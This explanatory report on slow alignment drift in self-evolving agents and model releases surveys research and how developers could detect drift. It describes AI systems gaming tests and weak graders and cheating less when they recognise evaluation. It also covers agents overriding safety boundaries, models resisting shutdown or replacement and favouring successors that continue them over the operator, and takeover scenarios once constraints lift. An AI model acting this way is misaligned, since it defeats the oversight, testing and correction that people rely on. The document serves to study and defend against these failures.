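The evolved agents failed 316 of 720 tests and the fixed agents failed none. One agent, for example, had changed a tool so that it removed sensitive details only when asked, instead of by default. Agents that could change their tools failed 56% of their tests, compared with 39% for agents that could change their instructions and 37% for those that could change their memory. Across models, the failure rate ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 61% for Kimi K2.5.

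The fixed agent's record of zero failures is partly a result of how the tests were selected. A search program rewrote the tests, looking for versions that the fixed agent passed and the evolved agent failed. A fairer comparison uses every version the search tried. On 3,435 attempts each, the evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the fixed agents 833 times (24%).

In 514 of these pairs only the evolved agent failed, and in 242 only the fixed one did. The difference of 272 is about a quarter of the evolved agents' failures, and that share is a better rough guide to how much self-evolution added to the failures. It still comes from a search for problems, so it doesn't estimate the risk in everyday use.

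Das and colleagues also had an AI judge look for a link between each failure and an earlier update. The judge, Kimi K2.5, was also one of the three models they tested. They acknowledge that attributing a failure to a particular update would require a comparison with an agent that lacked only that update. Still, the paired design is an improvement on measuring an agent before and after. Developers might accept the risk because self-evolution also raised the share of test tasks the agents completed from 36% to 47%.

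### Agents that stayed safe

Some agents changed themselves without becoming less safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite a file of core instructions that shapes their behaviour. The researchers gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and exposed them to 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. The paper reports that all four models resisted at least as well as before. Qwen3-32B improved most, with successful attacks falling from 53% to 33%.

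The agents probably became warier because so much of what they read on Moltbook was about attacks. Of the site's 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness. The coding agent in Shao and colleagues' study, by contrast, became more willing to act because its experience was a record of acting. The Moltbook test covered only hidden instructions, so the same agents could have become worse in other ways.

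In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, test the results and decide when to stop. Across 54 runs, the models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times without losing these stated values.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because a model's behaviour can change even when its prompt includes praise for honesty. GPT-4o's behaviour may hardly have changed. Stroganov compared its answers from before and after 20 of its rewrites, and a blind judge, also GPT-4o, showed no reliable preference between the two versions for any rewrite. The models also had no customers to please or scores to raise, so the experiment left out the pressure that produced the refund shortcut.

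### Drift within a long conversation

A long conversation can work like a small memory because the model's earlier replies stay in its prompt. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a user who says repeatedly that they are too tired to finish a report. The model has already concluded that the user cares about keeping their job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. The user eventually gives in, and their success makes them trust the model more, which strengthens the pattern.

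Yao offers a theory, illustrated with an invented scene, and assumes without evidence that the model chooses replies to keep the user talking. Yao does draw on a simulation by Chandra and others, in which even an ideally rational user could gradually come to believe something false.

A simple calculation shows how a user and a model could reinforce each other. Suppose a user is undecided about a false claim but asks about it in a way that leads the chatbot to agree. If the user treats every agreeing reply as new evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, five replies raise their confidence from 50% to 88%. Yet the replies only reflected the user's own leaning, so they were not independent evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile makes models more agreeable, which suggests that the model's side of this loop is realistic. Neither theory nor simulation can settle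 how often real users treat agreement as evidence in this way.

### Forgetting a habit or gaining an aim

An agent that has forgotten a safety habit and an agent that has acquired a new aim may take the same harmful action. A reminder or some retraining should help the first, but the second would respond to correction by looking for another way to achieve its aim.

The loss of alignment from self-training looks most like forgetting. Shao and colleagues tested a computer-use agent that refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it was trained on tasks chosen to address its own failures, but did neither afterward. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) finds that self-evolving agents also lose ordinary skills they had mastered, which suggests that the loss isn't specific to safety.

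An agent with fixed weights can't have forgotten anything in this sense. Its old habit is still there, but the notes in its prompt outweigh it. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, unsafe responses dropped substantially when the researchers removed the memory. Reminders sometimes work too. In the February 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted 86% of software projects that contained hidden malicious code, but only 3% after a prompt told it to check for danger. A reminder would not so easily stop an agent that wanted to run malicious code. Reminders are not reliable, though. GPT-5.2 kept giving unsafe responses in every customer service case even after being reminded.

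Agents also sometimes recognize a safety boundary and override it, usually to give a more complete or decisive answer. When Das and colleagues had another model annotate Kimi K2.5's written reasoning, it found such overrides in 21% of cases for the fixed agents and 39% for the evolved ones.

The refund agent comes closest to having a new aim, but it gave refunds to get high ratings, which its designers had given it as feedback. One could test this by making refunds lower the ratings and seeing whether the agent kept giving them, as it would if it had come to value refunds themselves. The collusion games come closest to such a test, and the agents in them stopped colluding when it did not benefit them. This fits the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 better than a lasting attachment to collusion. None of these experiments shows an agent that gained a new aim and then defended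 it against correction.

An agent can also become unsafe without any change in its habits or aims. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check permissions, to make them more efficient. One shortcut was to save a permission and check it again only when the user's access token changed. This passed every test until the researchers changed the rules so that someone could withdraw permission without changing the token. The program then kept acting without permission.

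In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept using an unsafe program because that program still had the best score on the old tests, even though a correct one was available each time. Rescoring the programs under the new rules removed all the unsafe ones on the main tests, but 3 of the 48 runs still failed on a separate set of tests. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried two methods, either checking every program fully before letting it run or going back to an earlier one that passed the current tests. Both methods ended with correct programs that were still over 43% cheaper to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the checks.

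## Why is slow drift hard to detect?

The unsafe permission programs stayed in use because their best scores came from an outdated test. Good scores can keep a slowly drifting model in use in a similar way. Its developers may compare it with the wrong version, ask it too few questions, or reuse questions that they already relied on to decide whether to release earlier versions. The model may recognise the test, and the people who judge it may have changed their own standards. Some of these problems are easy to fix, and others have no good solution yet.

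### Which version is the baseline?

Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions honestly, and its developer blocks any new version that scores more than two points below the previous one. If each update lowers the score by one point, every version passes, and after 20 updates the score is 70%. A rule that blocked any version scoring more than five points below the first one would have stopped the sixth update, at 84%.

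Developers' published assessments rely heavily on comparisons with recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mostly compares the model's harmlessness with that of Claude Opus 5. The newer model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often, and it scored slightly lower on election integrity, though within the margin of error. It was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. One would expect roughly this mix of rises and falls from noisy tests of a stable series of models, so it is no evidence of drift. But a reader could add up the changes over several releases only if Anthropic had kept the tests the same.

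Comparing a model with the previous one can also miss important signs of risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a fall in any score.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about tests of dangerous abilities. He writes that each model is modestly better than the last at biology tasks, and nobody has said what result would cross the next threshold. "The frog continues to boil," he remarks, and he doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic at least has fixed thresholds for those abilities, but a developer that judges honesty or flattery only against the previous model has no such threshold.

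A fixed baseline is easy to define. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a small Qwen model improve its answers to 189 tasks over as many as 20 rounds, and measured drift from the initial model in every round. Their reason was that comparisons between neighbouring rounds can hide a long-term change. They combined four distances between the first answer and the current one:

*drift index* = 0.38 × *meaning* + 0.29 × *distribution* + 0.21 × *structure* + 0.12 × *vocabulary*.

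Each distance is zero if nothing has changed. The meaning distance compares numerical summaries of the two answers, and the distribution distance compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. The structure distance covers features such as length and lists, and the vocabulary distance covers how often each word appears. For example, distances of 0.2 for meaning, 0.4 for distribution, 0.5 for structure and 0.3 for vocabulary would give an index of 0.33, below the limit of 0.44 that the researchers set using a small sample of tasks.

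The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 for code, maths and truthfulness. Sahoo and colleagues take this as a sign that their safeguards work, but a run stopped if its index passed the limit, which partly explains the low values. They also had no comparison run without the safeguards. They report in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged, and in another that 91.5% did.

A more basic problem is that the index measures changes in text. Correcting a badly wrong answer would raise it, while deleting "not" from medical advice would hardly affect it. As Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge, distance from the first model also does not show whether that model was aligned. The choice of baseline is the useful part of their method, and a developer could combine it with a better measure, such as the share of honest answers.

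Kaplan found that readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about three points between servers, so a developer who wants a reliable baseline should rerun the old model alongside the new one instead of relying on last year's score. The same AI judge should score both. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel in such a comparison, provided they stay the same and the judge can detect at least part of the change. They no longer cancel if a company upgrades its judge between releases.

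People outside the company may have no baseline, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and others tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name was the same both times, but the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Deliberate changes accumulate too. A developer might want its model to discuss drug doses more openly with doctors, and a few decisions like this could use up a five-point allowance. The developer would then have a good reason to reset the baseline, but doing so would also erase the record of any unwanted drift. Judging answers against a written standard avoids part of this problem, since people can revise the standard openly, one question at a time.

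### How many questions does it take?

A one-point fall is also hard to distinguish from chance. Models give different answers when someone asks the same question again, and any set of questions is only a sample. Kaplan uses a standard rule for the smallest change that a test can reliably detect, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. With two separate samples of *n* prompts, that is

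*smallest detectable change* = 2.8 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two versions' true rates of good answers. A test of this size raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real change of the stated size 80% of the time.

| Earlier version | Later version | Prompts needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | about 14,700 |
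| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |

A developer who used 680 prompts would notice a one-point fall after one update only about 9% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. But the developer could detect the total fall over 20 such updates with about 60 prompts by comparing the latest version with the first. A fixed baseline therefore also solves much of the noise problem, but only after the drift has built up.

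Asking both versions the same questions reduces the noise further. Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, and could detect a shift of about three points in a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest shift detectable with the same questions was about 6.5 to 11 points. With a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a fall in a model's refusal rate from 90% to 80% might not give a clear result. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the AI judge, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge.

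Large developers can afford to run 14,700 automated prompts, but the cost matters more when people have to write or judge the answers, or when the behaviour is rare. If a model's rate of serious misconduct rose from 0.4% to 0.9%, detecting the change would take about 4,000 prompts per version, even though the rate had more than doubled.

Averages can hide a large change in one trait. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score for seven traits did not change, although two of the traits had clearly shifted. If one of seven traits falls by 14 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only two.

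Testing every trait separately produces a false alarm in about one of every 20 tests. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two traits that had seemed to shift and tested them again. This time the self-interest score fell by 12 points instead of about 18. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers retest their most striking result, and the effect was still clearly there.

### Tests that lose value with use

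Each time developers use a test to choose between versions, its score becomes a less reliable guide, because the winning version may have scored best partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose four new versions of a system are exactly as good as the current one, and each gets a different result on a tenth of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. If their errors are independent, the best of the four will look, on average, about eight points better than the current version on a 16-question test and about two points better on a 256-question test.

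*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final score on them overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256.

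Such a loop can appear to make steady progress without improving. Hu and Tang gave a newer Qwen model instructions that were already good and let it try to improve them on two classification tasks. When the loops used 16 questions for selection, they showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points. Accuracy on unseen questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

In theory, a system could get worse with every improvement it reports. Hu and Tang prove that this happens if every proposed change is equally harmful, each is tested on new questions, and the system keeps any change that seems to help. If each change lowered performance by one point and one passed by luck in 40% of rounds, the system would lose eight points over 20 rounds while reporting eight gains. But their experiments provide little evidence of a real decline. A decline appeared in early runs on a banking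 task, but the average loss in the planned repeat was only 0.6 points, within the margin of error.

The average overstatement disappeared when the first and latest instructions were scored on 64 questions that the loop had never used. Individual estimates were still off by about six points, so a developer would need a few hundred unseen questions to measure changes of a few points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not improve the final results.

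These experiments measured accuracy, not values, and the models changed only their instructions. But the winner's curse comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores, so it should affect a score for honesty too. If selection inflates that score by 13 points, a real loss of 10 points will look like a gain of 3 points.

Hidden test questions also soon stop being an independent check, because developers use them to choose between models. A developer who rejects three candidate models because of their scores on hidden questions and releases the fourth has used those questions to select a model. Tests of honesty or tact therefore need a steady supply of new questions with answers that people have judged. A panel of AI judges is a poor substitute for people because AI judges share blind spots.

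### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can distort comparisons between versions. Recent models seem to recognise tests more often than earlier ones, and some change their behaviour when they do. A constant effect would do limited harm, because if every version behaved five points better in tests than in real use, the difference between any two versions would still be correct.

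Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness in its automated audits, in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity. An AI judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

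Other measurements also suggest that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which that model recognised the benchmark it was taking. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. Developers could use it to find the tests that models recognise most easily.

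In an outside test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across all of peralice's traps. Yet it exploited the flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression is that it lies and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, much of the apparent improvement came from recognising traps.

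Rising awareness could hide drift, as a hypothetical example using those two rates shows. If a model cheats 34% of the time when it does not recognise a test and 7% when it does, and it recognises a fifth of its tests, its measured rate is about 29%. Suppose a later version cheats 50% of the time when unaware and still 7% when aware, but recognises four-fifths of its tests. Its measured rate is about 16%. The developer would see cheating fall by almost half, while cheating in real use rose from 34% to 50%.

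OpenAI's own comparison, however, found that all six models it studied behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. The gap was widest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

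This is good evidence against the assumption that models always behave better when they know someone is testing them. It is less reassuring about drift, because a new version that guessed the purpose of tests more accurately could score higher without behaving better in real use. This would resemble the reward-seeking in o3.

Daniel Selsam goes much further in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that developers are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. He expects researchers to build traps that seem to offer a model new power, but the model will recognise the traps and behave well. Measures of alignment will therefore rise like any other benchmark, and models will argue persuasively that people should trust them. Selsam thinks such evidence of good behaviour may stop being trustworthy if AI becomes any more capable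 than it already is.

Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report argues against severe hidden misalignment partly from the company's experience with earlier models, but that experience is a weaker guide to a new model that recognises tests more often.

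Selsam's claim is strongest for behaviour that would appear only if a model thought it could escape control. Ordinary conversations don't offer that opportunity, so developers have to simulate it, and a capable model may notice. The claim is much weaker for flattery, careless advice or skipped safety checks, which happen in everyday use. Developers can look for these in real conversations and compare what they find with their test results, as OpenAI has begun to do.

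### Looking inside the model

Reading a model's internal activity could reveal a change that its answers don't show. Researchers can measure how far a later version's activations have moved along a direction linked to a trait, like the sycophancy direction described earlier. Kaplan used a published method of this kind on the models he had trained on varying amounts of harmful medical advice.

The internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, so they showed the drift that Qwen's reasoning had kept out of its answers. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the hidden drift was about 30 points on self-interest. But Kaplan took the readings with reasoning switched off, so in this case a developer could have learned much the same thing by asking the questions again without reasoning.

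Internal readings don't necessarily give an earlier warning either. Nghiem and others, who developed the method, found that it detected drift at about the same point in training as the model's responses became measurably misaligned. It is likely to help most with models that behave unusually well in tests. Kaplan describes an experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had created that difference themselves.

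The comparison works best between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it. Two models trained separately from scratch have no common set of activations, so researchers must find the direction separately in each, and the two readings may not measure quite the same thing. Researchers also need a list of traits to look for and access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. And if developers train a model to produce good readings, the detector may become less reliable.

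### When people's standards shift

Human judgement is the usual check on all these measures, but using AI can change that judgement. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

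*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that AI can also amplify people's biases and pass them back. Participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and chose "sad" about 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time. People who then worked with it became more likely to choose "sad" themselves. Participants across the experiments often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them, so asking raters whether they have changed would be a poor check for drift.

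*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) suggests that this could happen to a whole society. Models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and learn them again from what those users write, until the beliefs become entrenched. The researchers simulated this loop. In records of real chatbot use, they also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of conversations after new GPT versions came out. These drops fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because a new version may attract different users or kinds of task, and less variety doesn't necessarily mean that people have moved towards the model's views.

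The experiments show that AI can shift people's judgements, at least for a short time. None followed the same people as they rated answers from several releases of an AI model, which would most directly test whether raters come to accept a model's faults.

Small shifts in raters' standards between releases would be enough to hide a large drift. Suppose that a model and its raters both start at 80 on a 100-point scale of frankness. Each release is two points less frank than the last, and between releases the raters move halfway towards the current model. The model never falls more than four points below what the raters expect. After 20 releases the model is at 40, and raters who had kept their original standard would see a 40-point gap.

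Developers could check for changes in raters' standards by mixing old answers into each new batch without telling the raters. If the raters score those answers differently from before, their standards have changed. Developers could also compare the raters with people who rarely use AI, though such people may become hard to find and may differ from the raters in many other ways.

Neither method shows whether the change is a mistake. Raters may become less impressed by blunt answers because a model has flattered them for years, or because they have learned that bluntness often does harm. To tell, people would have to look at the reasons for the change, and they might ask an AI system to help.

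### What could a careful search still miss?

A steady loss of honesty in everyday answers, weaker refusals, and flattery that increases with each release are easy to overlook but not hard to find. A developer that kept its first model could detect a 20-point change with a modest test by giving that model and the latest one the same new questions. The main obstacle is that someone has to decide in advance to measure the right trait, which OpenAI had not done for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Existing methods can also find drift that appears only with reasoning switched off, or only when a model works as an agent, but this takes more tests.

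A careful search could miss two kinds of drift. One is a change in what a model would do with a rare opportunity, such as a real chance to escape control, if the model can tell real opportunities from staged ones. Its everyday behaviour might not change at all, and readings of its internals are not yet reliable enough to show whether it has drifted. The other is a change in the model's views on a question of judgement, if people's views have shifted along with them. The evidence for both is still limited, because the tests of evaluation awareness mostly involve cheating and safety decisions in ordinary tasks, and the experiments on people were short.

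Most of the remedies depend on things a developer can't recreate later: working copies of old models, the judges that scored them, and ratings from people who had not yet spent years using AI.

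## Can slow drift become fast, or end in a sudden takeover?

Drift accumulates with each update, so developers who update their systems more often have less time to preserve old models and human ratings. A thousand updates take about 19 years at one a week, but only 100 days at ten a day. If each update has a 0.1% chance of causing undetected drift, as assumed earlier, the chance that the system has drifted after a thousand updates is 63% on either schedule. But a company that reviewed its models every three months would have about 13 updates to examine at each review on the slow schedule and about 900 on the fast one.

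Fast drift should be easier to notice than slow drift, though it leaves less time to respond. Raters could get used to flattery that grew over 19 years, but they would have much less time to adjust if the same change took 100 days.

### How much faster is AI research getting?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, conducted the closest outside study of a leading AI company, spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

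The estimate varies a lot with the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so nobody outside can check the central conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

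Even on METR's account, people still do the most important work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, looked at how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents still fail. The agents finished 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks on the code that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

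These percentages don't translate directly into speed. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, so the true effect could be much smaller. It could also be larger if cheap agents let researchers do work they would never have attempted otherwise. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warned that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

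Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if progress would otherwise have slowed, but only the October finding was a measurement.

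If research moved twice as fast and updates became twice as frequent, 19 years of weekly updates would fit into less than ten years, but not into 100 days. Self-evolving agents are a more likely source of several updates a day, because they can rewrite their memories after every task, regardless of how fast research is moving.

### Would a model build its successor in its own image?

Automated research also gives models more influence over the later models they help to design, train or evaluate. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested what models would choose to do with that influence. They trained versions of five open models to hold different ideas of what "I" refers to: the model's weights, one running process, the whole family of related models, its goal, or its preferences. The training data for each idea was 1,200 short answers describing what the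 model was and what would end it. The researchers removed anything that expressed a wish, a plan or a value judgement.

They then gave the models an invented scenario in which the model had built a more capable successor on its operator's instruction and would soon retire. It had to decide whether to make the successor its own continuation, an individual that obeyed the model ahead of the operator, or one that followed the operator. The table shows the average percentage of answers for each choice.

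| What "I" refers to | Continuation of the model | Obeys the model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no identity training | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| One running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

A successor has new weights and runs as a new process, but it can belong to the same family or have the same goal and preferences. The models therefore tended to claim the successor as themselves when it could count as the same "I". In another scenario, the models set the mix of examples that would teach the successor what it was. Each of the five groups gave its own idea half of the mix in 67% to 88% of answers.

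Hao and Ho describe the models as choosing continuation against the operator's instruction, but in their summary of the scenario the operator asks for a successor without specifying what kind. A continuation of a well-behaved model might also behave well. The models chose each answer from a short list in a hypothetical situation and could not act on their choices. The researchers also used only one random seed.

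The original models also answered a question that may matter more for drift. They had to choose whether a successor would receive their own preferences or different ones, and could not leave the choice to the operator. They chose their own preferences in 98% of answers. So a model may defer to its operator when that is an option, and otherwise pass on its own preferences. If those have drifted, its successor would start with the drift. Roe and colleagues found that copying a trait need not strengthen it, but their models usually stayed stable because each cycle restarted from an original that had not drifted.

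A developer could correct a drifted model by replacing it, but identity training also changed how the models responded to being replaced. The original models approved being shut down and replaced by an unrelated model in 58% of decided answers. Approval fell to 18% among models that identified with their weights and 13% among those that identified with their preferences. Both groups were more willing than the originals to be replaced by an identical copy, but that would not correct the drift, because the copy would have the same values. If these choices carry over to real behaviour, a small change in how a model describes itself could make its other faults harder to correct.

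A model could also influence its successors through the written principles that developers use in training. In November 2026, Naam tested models that edited their own guiding documents. The edits strengthened the honesty rules, but some models also claimed more independence. Stronger honesty could make drift easier to find, because a model would be more likely to admit to it, but more independence could make drift harder to reverse, and a developer who reviewed only the honesty rules would miss that change.

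### Biased advice about alignment

Developers also ask models how to make the next models safe. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam fears that models may already be close to systematically biasing this advice because of preferences about their supervisor's reaction or the training of future models. Advice that protects a model's own preferences would be more dangerous than ordinary sycophancy toward a supervisor, since following it could make those preferences permanent.

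Selsam offers this as a fear and gives no example of biased advice. But a slight bias would be hard to detect. Suppose a model advises on 200 close decisions about training, with the evidence evenly balanced in each. An unbiased adviser would recommend the option that preserves the model's own preferences about 100 times, and a slightly biased one might do so 110 times. An unbiased adviser would reach 110 or more by luck about 9% of the time. Over 2,000 decisions, the same bias would produce about 1,100 such recommendations, far too many to be explained by luck. To detect this, though, someone would have to record all the decisions and know which option favoured the model.

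Developers could test for the bias more directly by adapting the experiment on o3. They could teach one copy of a model that a certain training method would preserve its preferences, teach another copy that the method would change them, and ask both whether to use it. The method's technical merits could not explain any difference in their advice. Nobody appears to have run this test on alignment advice.

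One of OpenAI's reasons for building an automated AI researcher is that it could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. That is a good reason if people can check the results. It is fairly easy to check a proof or a working defence, but harder to check advice about which experiment to run next or how to read an ambiguous result.

### When constraints lift

Slow drift could end in a sudden takeover if a model's values changed for years while its situation kept its behaviour the same. On the scale used earlier, a model that values cooperation at 95 needs a 95% chance of success before a takeover attempt is worthwhile. If its chance starts at 5% and rises by one point with each update, an attempt becomes worthwhile only after 90 updates. If drift also lowers the value of cooperation by two points with each update, the two numbers meet at 35 after only 30 updates. The model's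 behaviour need not change before then, and the 31st update would look much like the others.

Some of this has happened on a small scale. The hundredfold difference in break-ins between OpenAI's test conditions and ChatGPT's ordinary setup came from a change of setting, without any gradual change in the models.

The weak point of this route is that it requires a model to come to value power, or something that power would bring, while staying competent and passing every test. Most of the drift in experiments led to flattery, carelessness or a loss of refusals, none of which involves a plan. Clymer and colleagues also pointed out that further haphazard changes should tend to disrupt hidden misalignment.

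Developers also usually give an agent more access in steps, and a model that misjudged its chances of taking over would reveal itself at one of them. A more careful system might wait, but slow drift alone is no reason to expect a system to become more careful.

### When change feeds itself

Drift could also speed up by itself if drifted models produced successors that had drifted further. Suppose that a one-point loss of alignment in one model leads it to cause a further loss of *r* points in the next, which causes *r*² points in the one after that. The total loss is

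1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

If *r* is below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.9, the loss reaches about nine points after 20 models and never exceeds ten. With *r* = 1.1, it reaches about 57 points after 20 models and is still growing. The two series are hard to tell apart at first, since the second model adds 0.9 points in one and 1.1 in the other. As with Kasirzadeh's threshold, a small difference near the threshold can have a large effect, though hers concerns how much disruption a society can absorb and this one concerns how developers build AI. The collusion games, where early success drew in more agents, also had a tipping point.

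*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent could rewrite both a second agent and its own method of improving that agent. The researchers planted tasks that used untrusted security certificates, and the first agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks.

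That fault persisted, but nothing in the description suggests that it grew, so it matches an original error that clean training failed to remove, not an *r* above 1. It also began with deliberate sabotage. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a few rounds of good data will remove a bad habit. Pu and colleagues add that when a system changes how it improves itself, earlier checks may no longer apply. If it can also change how it is scored, a higher score may mean only that the system is measuring something else.

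The speed of AI research could have its own threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration METR found compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It may not compound, because a more capable agent is not necessarily better at producing further improvements, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. An agent could write better code in every generation while using the same method to improve itself. In the formula, each gain would then add about as much as the last, or less.

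Fast improvement in ability also doesn't have to mean fast drift. Davidson argued that the loop can work in people's favour if each generation helps make the next one better aligned. Acceleration makes alignment improve or worsen sooner. No experiment has measured *r* for alignment across a series of full-sized models, and two or three generations would hardly be enough to tell an *r* of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

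### When people can no longer resist

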